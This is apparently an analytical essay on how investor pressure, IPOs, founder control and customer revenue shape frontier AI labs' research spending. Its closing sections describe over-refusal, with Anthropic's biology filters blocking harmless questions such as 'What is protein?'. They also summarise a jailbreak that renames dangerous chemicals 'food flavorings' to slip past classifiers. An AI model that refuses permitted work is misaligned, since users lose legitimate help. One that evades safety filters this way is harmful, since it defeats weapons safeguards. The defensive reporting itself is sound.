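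Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) explains how this could happen even if everyone acts rationally. In his model, managers care about both today's share price and the company's future, and they can raise this year's profit by secretly giving up more profit later.

Suppose a manager can add $1 million to this year's profit by postponing research that would have been worth $1.5 million next year. Investors see the higher profit but don't know that the research was postponed. Because good profits usually last, investors value the company at $5 million more. After a while they learn that every manager does this, so they subtract $1 million from whatever profit a company reports. But if one manager refuses to postpone research, that company reports $1 million less than the others, investors still subtract $1 million, and the company's value drops by $5 million.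 So all the managers keep postponing research, and all the companies are poorer.

The pressure grows when managers care more about the current share price, for example because they fear a takeover or plan to sell more shares. Being private does little to protect a laboratory from this pressure if it has to raise money every few months. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and other executives briefing major investors before the company's listing, partly to calm concern about a single quarter of slower growth.

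Stein's model shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Some of the best evidence on delay comes from medicine. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams used the fact that a cancer trial usually has to run until researchers can see whether patients live longer. Patients with advanced cancer die sooner, so their trials finish sooner. Trials of treatments for early cancer take much longer, and trials of prevention take the longest.

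Companies ran fewer trials for the kinds and stages of cancer in which patients survive longer. To check whether this was only because advanced cancer is more urgent or easier to study, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, for which regulators often accept an early sign of success, such as a change in blood or bone marrow, in place of survival. For these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. The link between longer survival and fewer trials was also stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. The researchers estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

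Impatience is only one possible reason companies avoid long projects. A drug company normally files its patent before trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. A three-year trial leaves up to 17 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves up to five, so even a perfectly patient company would prefer the shorter trial. In the break-even rule, delay can reduce s, the share of the gain that the firm keeps, as well as postpone the gain. The study gives strong evidence that companies avoid long projects, but much weaker evidence that investors are the cause.

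Benchmark scores give investors early signs of an AI laboratory's progress, which they can reward years before the laboratory makes a profit. Relying on these signs is risky because a laboratory can raise its scores faster than it makes its systems more useful, just as a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

### What happens to research when a company goes public

Public companies differ from private ones in many ways, so simply comparing their research proves little. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein instead compared companies that had all applied for an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, between 1985 and 2003. About 1,500 completed the sale and about 320 withdrew.

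Companies that withdraw may be weaker, which would bias even this comparison. But many withdraw because the stock market falls while they are looking for buyers for their shares. Bernstein therefore used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each application as a source of chance variation. Of two similar companies that applied in the same year, the one that met a worse market was more likely to stay private, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research.

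Going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change significantly. Leading inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies also used the money they raised to buy other firms and their patents. Going public therefore seems to have shifted companies from doing their own exploratory research towards buying the results of other firms' research, much like the large firms that cut back on science after 1980.

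The estimate applies to companies, most of them small, whose decision to go public depended on a modest change in the market. Patent citations are also a poor measure of research at AI laboratories, which keep many of their best ideas secret. Still, the estimate is the most convincing evidence available that going public itself changes research, and a 40 percent effect is too large to dismiss.

Bernstein also found a smaller decline where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. That fits Stein's explanation that managers hurry because the market can punish them.

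### How OpenAI changed what it offered investors

OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, and each change let investors keep more of the gain from general research. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but donations came to only about $130 million. Donors get no financial return if a long shot succeeds, so the potential payoff that attracts venture capitalists gives them no reason to give more.

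In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap doesn't reduce the value of the investment in the example of a 5 percent chance of a hundredfold return, but it matters a great deal to an investor hoping for a larger, less likely return. It reduces the expected value of a 1 percent chance of a thousandfold return from ten times the stake to the stake itself.

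Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. It received rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft was thus paying for general research that it would lose access to once the research fully succeeded. The later agreement defined AGI by $100 billion in profits, a figure taken from the maximum due to early investors. This made commercial sense because Microsoft could expect a large return before it lost any rights. But it was an odd definition of intelligence, since it would have excluded a system that could do every human job but earned little.

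By 2024 investors were asking for more than a capped return. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to arrange an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

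OpenAI's new structure, which took effect in October 2025, let investors pay for general AI and expect to profit from it. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. A panel of independent experts would have to confirm any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 whether or not that happened.

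### Laboratories with nothing to sell

OpenAI had a famous product by then, but other laboratories raised money on little more than their founders' reputations. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would make only one product, a safe system more intelligent than people, and that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

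Investors put in $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion by April 2025 at $32 billion. The company had no revenue at either date, so the sixfold rise reflected only what later investors were willing to pay. A laboratory like this doesn't have to satisfy customers, but it depends more on its next investors, who have no sales figures to judge it by.

Safe Superintelligence also depends on keeping its people. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross. In November 2025 the company still had no product, and Sutskever said in an interview that he might, after all, release something before reaching superintelligence. He thought it was useful for people to see powerful AI, and that progress might take longer than he had planned for.

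Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a product much sooner. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had anything to sell, and by October it was selling a tool that helps customers adapt open-weight models. Several founders soon left, including Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, whose later moves in and out of Meta show how easily rivals can hire the researchers who are a young laboratory's main asset.

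Investors still fund companies that have no product. Yann LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, a project that begins with basic research. A billion dollars is a lot for a company without customers, but it would not pay for many generations of frontier models. Pre-product funding can give a laboratory a few years without commercial pressure, but to stay at the frontier after that, it needs revenue, a rich owner, or a very large number of new shareholders.

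### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised money from new shareholders even though it had plenty of revenue. It raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, then went public in November at $83 a share, above its proposed range (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It received about $91.6 billion from the public sale, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion worth of shares, so most early investors were evidently in no hurry to sell.

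Another $26 billion came from seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They bought non-voting shares at the same price. All of them make chips or rent out computers, so they may profit from what Anthropic spends even if its shares do badly. They can therefore be more patient than an ordinary shareholder.

In its registration statement, Anthropic defines its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", rather than offering investors a particular narrow product with general research as a sideline. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is using AI to improve the next generation of AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also notes that shareholders should expect no dividends, so they can profit only if the company becomes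 more valuable, which on this plan depends on general capability.

Investors' votes will not affect that plan. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the two special shares that control Anthropic. One belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and use the share to elect a majority of the board. The founders use their share to elect the remaining members.

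The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which at the listing price gives them roughly 9 percent of the company in total. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, after which they would own less than 2 percent and still cast 50.1 percent of the votes. Selling new shares cannot dilute this voting power. It ends only after their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes follow those of the public shareholders.

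Buyers accepted these terms readily. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and fell to about $95 that afternoon. Pejic reports that they had fallen to about $82 by late November and passed $110 on December 1. He credits the recovery to Anthropic's entry into a major share index, which obliges some funds to buy, and to news of its models' discoveries in cryptography. Anthropic does not sell those discoveries, so investors may have been rewarding a sign of general ability. But the company's value rose by about $500 billion in a week, and its prospects can hardly have changed that much, so a manager could learn very little from such a price about what research to fund.

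### The fall in AI shares and OpenAI's wait

Anthropic sold its shares in a poor market. According to Pejic, AI shares had fallen that autumn, and commentators treated the listing as a test of whether investors would still buy them. He writes that conditions for AI listings have become more hostile since June, with higher interest rates and a growing political backlash. Many of the companies in Bernstein's study withdrew because the market was weak, but Anthropic was strong enough to go ahead.

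OpenAI was already considering a delay to its IPO in June, so the autumn fall in AI shares cannot have been the original cause. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. By September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", though the headline of Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) adds that markets were not to blame. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connects the delay with concern about safety.

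Waiting may well have become more expensive for OpenAI. In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it wanted no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Pejic thinks public investors would value OpenAI at far less than even the reduced figure, since they can now buy shares in Anthropic, which has higher revenue and much smaller losses. OpenAI needs a lot of capital, and a low price would bring in less of it and make it harder to persuade anyone that its research is about to pay off. Investors are still paying for general AI, but they have begun to compare the laboratories developing it.

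### Does founder control protect long research?

Anthropic prepared the founders' extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Bernstein's finding about chief executives who chair their boards gives this some support. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board, so the two roles are legally separate but hardly separate for the purposes of Bernstein's argument.

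Figures on returns seem to support founder control too. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of voting stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on keeping control when investors are very eager to buy, which tends to happen at the best companies. The figures also measure share prices, and a company's shares can do well for three years without it doing any long-term research.

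Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held a majority of the votes in 2019, so no other shareholder could have stopped them from training much larger language models that year. Brin now says that Google should have invested more. Control let the founders be patient, but they still had to want to spend the money and know what to spend it on.

Anthropic's founders control the company, but the share price still matters to them. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the sum of its cash when it filed and the proceeds of the listing. If it has to raise another $20 billion by selling shares, it will need to sell about 240 million at $83 each, or twice as many at half that price. The price also affects employees who are paid partly in shares. The founders don't need to worry about shareholders dismissing them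 after a bad year, but several bad years could still force them to cut research.

The same votes remove a check on bad decisions. Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, so they cannot replace founders who waste money on a hopeless line of research or cut long-term research to win a race. Even with more votes, shareholders might do little to limit danger, because they mostly want returns, and people who own no shares would bear most of the harm from the "catastrophic or existential risks" that Anthropic describes to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

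That leaves the trust. Its appointees have been a majority of the board since April 2026, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, points out, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to judging AI safety.

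OpenAI's history suggests that formal powers of this kind are weaker than they look. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which answered to no shareholder, dismissed Altman. Nearly all employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. If Anthropic's trustees wanted to overrule its founders, they would face the same threat from employees, who could also vote against the trustees.

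Founder control probably protects long-term research at Anthropic from one kind of pressure, a revolt by impatient shareholders. This protection is worth most while the company has plenty of cash. But founder control also removes a check on the founders, and that loss lasts as long as three founders stay, however much cash the company has.

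## How product revenue pays for research and steers it

Founders who control a lab can keep funding research only while they have money, and at a frontier lab much of that money now comes from customers. Sales pay for compute, which the lab divides between serving customers and doing research. The research produces the next model, which brings in more sales if it beats rivals' models. This cycle gives the lab more to spend each time, but it also gives customers some influence over what the researchers work on.

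### Anthropic's sales and its computing bill

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The research group Epoch AI tracks this spending, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at about threefold a year. Until recently, revenue from Anthropic's customers covered only part of the cost. The table combines half-year figures from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) with third-quarter figures from Anthropic's amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and by the research firm Sacra.

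| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.163 | 2.334 | $0.50 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.286 | 8.945 | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.956 | 9.863 | $1.72 |

The last column is not a profit margin, because the compute bill includes research as well as service and leaves out salaries and other costs.

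Each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, more than in the third. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, and the compute bill rose by about $4.3 billion. Anthropic blames the lower return on compute it rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on these rentals, about half of the third quarter's compute bill. Anthropic could have turned customers away or taken chips from its researchers, but it seems to have preferred to pay the higher price.

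Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. But the loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Over the first nine months of the year, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Its customers were therefore paying for its research, apart from any equipment it bought outright.

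### Why OpenAI's figures are hard to compare

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) calculates the loss from one newspaper's figure for profit margin and another's for revenue, so it is approximate. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports that the loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including that pay brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

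*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin, which also leaves out pay in shares, was 15 percent, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Differences in accounting can hardly explain a gap of more than $13 billion between the two companies.

Their revenues are harder to compare. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. Suppose the customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the compute costs $50. Anthropic would report $2.00 of revenue per dollar of compute. A lab that counted only the $80 it received would report $1.60, though the sale and profit were the same. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate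 reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that OpenAI may not measure revenue as Anthropic does.

Run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year, need even more care. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Revenue covered about 38% of costs, which included $19.18 billion for research and development. Investors covered the difference, and OpenAI expects to need them for years. It has projected that it will pay out $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Sacra cites.

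### How the labs divide their compute

No lab fully discloses how it splits compute between research and customers, but some partial figures exist. Epoch AI has estimates for Anthropic and for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures below are the payments to Microsoft that Zitron found in the audited accounts.

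| Lab and period | Research ($ million) | Serving customers ($ million) | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60 percent |
| OpenAI, payments to Microsoft, 2025 | 10,590 | 6,047 | 64 percent |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79 percent |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95 percent |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimate somewhat speculative because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections. OpenAI also buys compute from other suppliers, and some of what it paid Microsoft for research may not have been for compute. The general pattern is still believable. A lab must pay for research before it has many customers, so Z.ai, which had only $27 million of revenue in the period, spent almost all of its compute budget on research.

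The share of revenue that Anthropic spends on serving customers seems to have shrunk as sales grew. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the first-half compute bill went to serving customers. That is at most $3 billion for $16.3 billion of sales, or about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The two estimates come from different sources and may not count the same things, so the improvement could be smaller. But even if it is only half as large as it looks, most of each additional dollar of sales is available for something other than serving customers.

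"Research," however, includes both training a model that the lab will sell next month and running an experiment that may never lead to a product. Anthropic has published one small breakdown of its research compute, for a week in July 2026. AI-driven research used about 12 percent of it and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Outsiders still cannot tell how much of a lab's research compute goes to work that is years from a product.

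### What pulls research towards narrow work

Large customers can ask for the features they want. By the end of September, about 250 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over twelve months, and more than 1,900 had paid at least $1 million. A bank that spends $10 million a year may want a connection to its own records or a record of every action the model takes, and a sales manager will take the request seriously. Much of this work is adaptation, and it is useful mainly to other banks.

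Scarce compute also raises the real cost of research. Suppose a lab earns $5 for each dollar of compute it uses to serve customers, roughly what the estimates for Anthropic imply. If the lab has chips to spare, a research project that uses $1 million of compute costs it $1 million. If customers are waiting and the lab cannot get more chips, the same project costs it $5 million in lost sales. If the lab can rent extra chips at twice the usual price, the project costs $2 million, so renting compute at short notice makes research less expensive to continue, even at a high price.

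The shortage may get worse. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. This gives managers good reason to favour research that brings quick benefits. A project that halves the computing needed for each answer frees chips within weeks, while a study of an untested kind of network uses chips and may never free any.

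Quarterly results push in the same direction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. By early November the commitments had reached $895.4 billion. Spread evenly over the two decades they cover, they would come to about $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic was already spending, though the payments probably won't be even. If sales fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips that it had too few customers to use. Researchers might then get more compute, unless the company needed cash and rented the chips out.

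### Why the next general model still comes first

A lab that sells one model to everybody earns more from improving that model than from most work it could do for a single industry. If lawyers provide 5 percent of a lab's revenue, a legal feature that raises sales to them by a fifth adds 1 percent to the total. A better model that raises every customer's spending by 2 percent adds twice as much, and the lab doesn't have to know how customers use it.

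Customers seem to find more uses for a general model once they have it. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. Some of that growth comes from companies that had only begun to try Claude, so the rate can't last. But few suppliers of a product for one task could sell nine times as much of it to the same customers.

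Falling prices also force a lab to keep improving its model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today will cost about $53 in three months and less than $8 in a year. A lab that kept selling the same capability at the going price would need 13 times as many sales after a year to keep its revenue steady. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

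Anthropic lost far less revenue than these figures might suggest. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cut its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. Epoch AI's measure tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and many customers don't switch to that model. More importantly, many customers replace last year's models with more capable new ones, so a lab can avoid most of the fall in price as long as it has a better model to sell them.

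A lab that falls behind its rivals soon sees the effect in its revenue. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which Mowshowitz connects with a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', though he notes that demand may also be seasonal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months, but argues that customers who have built a model into their software and compliance rules stay much longer. The best use of a lab's next dollar may therefore depend on its position. A lab that is ahead can afford to spend on integration, which keeps its customers, while a lab that is behind must first catch up on the general model.

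### Selling to companies and selling to consumers

Anthropic and OpenAI relied on different customers to help fund their research. Anthropic concentrated on businesses, especially programmers, while OpenAI built the largest consumer product in AI and then had to find ways to make money from it.

How customers pay affects which research is worth doing. Businesses that build on a model usually pay for the amount of text it reads and writes, so a model that can work on a hard job for hours earns more than one that stops after a minute. Subscribers pay the same however much they use it, and free users pay nothing, so with them the lab gains most from making ordinary answers cheap to produce. Advertising gives the lab a further reason to keep people coming back. These differences are limited, because both labs use closely related models for all their customers and cheaper answers help everywhere.

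In December 2025, after Google released a strong new version of Gemini, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling OpenAI staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other work. According to press reports of the memo, he delayed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. These were also products, so the memo is better evidence that OpenAI chose its general product over narrow ones than that it chose products over research.

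Some researchers nevertheless saw a turn away from long-term work. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to explore research he said was hard to do there. The next month, the Financial Times reported that other senior staff had left over the emphasis on ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, replied that long-term research still received most of its compute and investment. The 2025 accounts fit his claim that research came before service, but they can't settle the dispute because research spending includes the cost of training the next ChatGPT model.

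OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, though Sam Altman had once called them a last resort. By August, ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, around 2.5 percent of the company's revenue, so they can't yet have much influence on research.

Business sales have changed OpenAI far more. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said that business sales had doubled during the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue. OpenAI's products for coding and other work had 20 million weekly users by mid-August. OpenAI has perhaps the best-known consumer product in the industry, but it has moved towards the customers Anthropic started with. This suggests that businesses are the better source of money for frontier research, at least for now. Consumers may become more valuable if advertising grows as it did at Google.

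### Why coding is an unusual product

Anthropic's main success with businesses has been Claude Code, a tool that writes, runs and corrects programs in a developer's own files. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis credits it with making Anthropic the clear leader in selling AI to businesses at a profit. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding in large companies at 54 percent and its annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion. At that rate it would have supplied only about 5 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Coding's real share must be a good deal larger, because the figure was probably out of date by then and programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools. PitchBook also warns that relying on one market would hurt Anthropic if spending on coding levelled off or moved to specialised tools.

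Coding tools sell well partly because programmers are expensive. If a company pays a programmer $150,000 a year and a tool saves a tenth of her time, the company comes out ahead as long as the tool costs less than $15,000 a year. Programmers, unlike hospital staff, can also start using a new tool without waiting for their employer to redesign the whole business.

Training a model to write programs is also much easier than training it for most other office work. A developer gives the model a task from a real software project, runs the model's program against a set of tests, and rewards the model if the tests pass. A computer can do this millions of times without a person reading anything. Suppose one run of the tests costs a cent, while a lawyer who charges $200 an hour needs half an hour to judge a contract. A million checks would then cost $10,000 for programs and $100 million for contracts.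 However, a program can pass all the tests and still be slow, insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain.

A lab can then use the coding model it sells to speed up work on the model's successor, because its researchers spend much of their time writing programs to prepare data, run experiments and measure results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and does not measure how much faster the work goes. Even so, a legal or medical product could not do as much for the lab that makes it. AT&T's telephone network used Bell Labs' inventions but did little to help invent the next ones.

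Coding ability is therefore useful beyond the narrow market for coding products. A model that can write and run programs can also sort a spreadsheet, search a thousand documents or operate other software. OpenAI now groups its coding and general work products together. A lab that concentrates on programmers may be paying for a general system without having to guess what its other customers will want.

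In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

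The loop may help widen that gap. Revenue from coding pays for compute, the lab uses the compute where it can easily check the results, and the next model is even better at coding. Such a model would be general in the range of tasks it attempts, but it would do some better than others.

The gap also limits how much coding can speed up research. Suppose writing and testing programs takes up 60 percent of a research project, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole project would go about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming could not make it more than 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before to choose a question and decide whether a surprising result means anything. Still, a 2.2-fold speed-up would matter a lot to a lab whose lead over its rivals lasts six months.

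Labs can also pay to make open-ended work easier to check, as Harvey did with the marking schemes for its simulated legal assignments. These schemes capture only part of what makes legal advice good, but training on them improved Harvey's model, and the method can be used in any field whose experts are willing to write down what they look for. Each new field needs its own paid experts, so labs will tend to start with fields such as law and finance, where customers spend the most.

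## What safety costs a maker of general systems

A model that is good at writing programs is also good at finding flaws in other people's programs. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Claude Mythos model to the general public because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which runs on a newer Mythos model behind strict filters. A firm whose software only reviews contracts doesn't have to withhold its best product for this reason.

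A *safety cost* is any money, time, performance or sales that a firm gives up to make a system less harmful. A firm pays for testing and outside audits once per model, however many people use it. The costs of filters and monitoring recur with each use, and include the harmless requests that filters refuse by mistake. A firm also loses sales when it delays or restricts a release or turns customers away. Firms can often swap one of these costs for another, so a single figure for "the cost of safety" usually leaves some of them out.

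### What a filter adds to each answer

The clearest published measurements concern Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, small AI models that monitor a conversation and stop it if it turns to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on example conversations generated from its plain-language rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. That version also raised compute costs by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

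The first version checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" and the answer would look innocent by itself. A new filter that read both together more than halved the number of successful attacks, but added 50 percent to compute costs. Anthropic therefore put a *linear probe* in front of it, a check that needs much less compute because it reuses numbers the model computed while writing its answer. Only the exchanges the probe flags go on to the filter. If the filter uses half as much compute as the answer itself, and the probe flags one exchange in fifty, the average overhead is 1 percent.

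Anthropic's actual overhead is now about 1 percent, and wrong refusals fell to 0.05 percent during a month of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the conference paper on the new system, reports one-fortieth the overhead of the filter that reads everything. That filter's overhead was 50 percent, so the new system's would be 1.25 percent, which is consistent with the figure of about 1 percent.

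Savings like this are worth a great deal to a large lab. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic spent at most $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. An extra 23.7 percent would be at most about $700 million, and an extra 1 percent at most $30 million. Testing the new system was cheap by comparison. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious weakness. Their 1,700 hours of work would have cost $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The 1 percent covers only the weapons filters, though, and Anthropic measured it on models it had released before Fable 5.

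### When a filter refuses the wrong person

Fable 5 needed much broader filters because it could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic could have delayed the launch for the weeks or months needed to build a precise filter. Instead, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answered those questions. Even "What is protein?", asked by a reporter for Understanding AI, was sent to the weaker model.

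As a result, the product worked normally for most buyers, as it would for an accountant, but hardly at all for a few, as it would for a biologist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the independent testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once letting the weaker model answer the blocked questions and once counting each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index of work tasks only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

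An update on August 7 cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests, but the filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September it released Fable 5.1, with roughly 60 percent fewer interventions in cybersecurity for some users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. He gives no number, so the size of the lost sales is unknown.

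Monitoring put off some customers too. To catch misuse, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions under those terms. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic has since offered businesses a safeguard that it says protects their data as much as not keeping it would.

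### Why generality cuts both ways

A lab that sells one model for hundreds of uses can protect all of them with the same filters and safety team, just as one pretraining run serves them all. If hundreds of small firms each trained a model from scratch, each would have to repeat some of the safety work.

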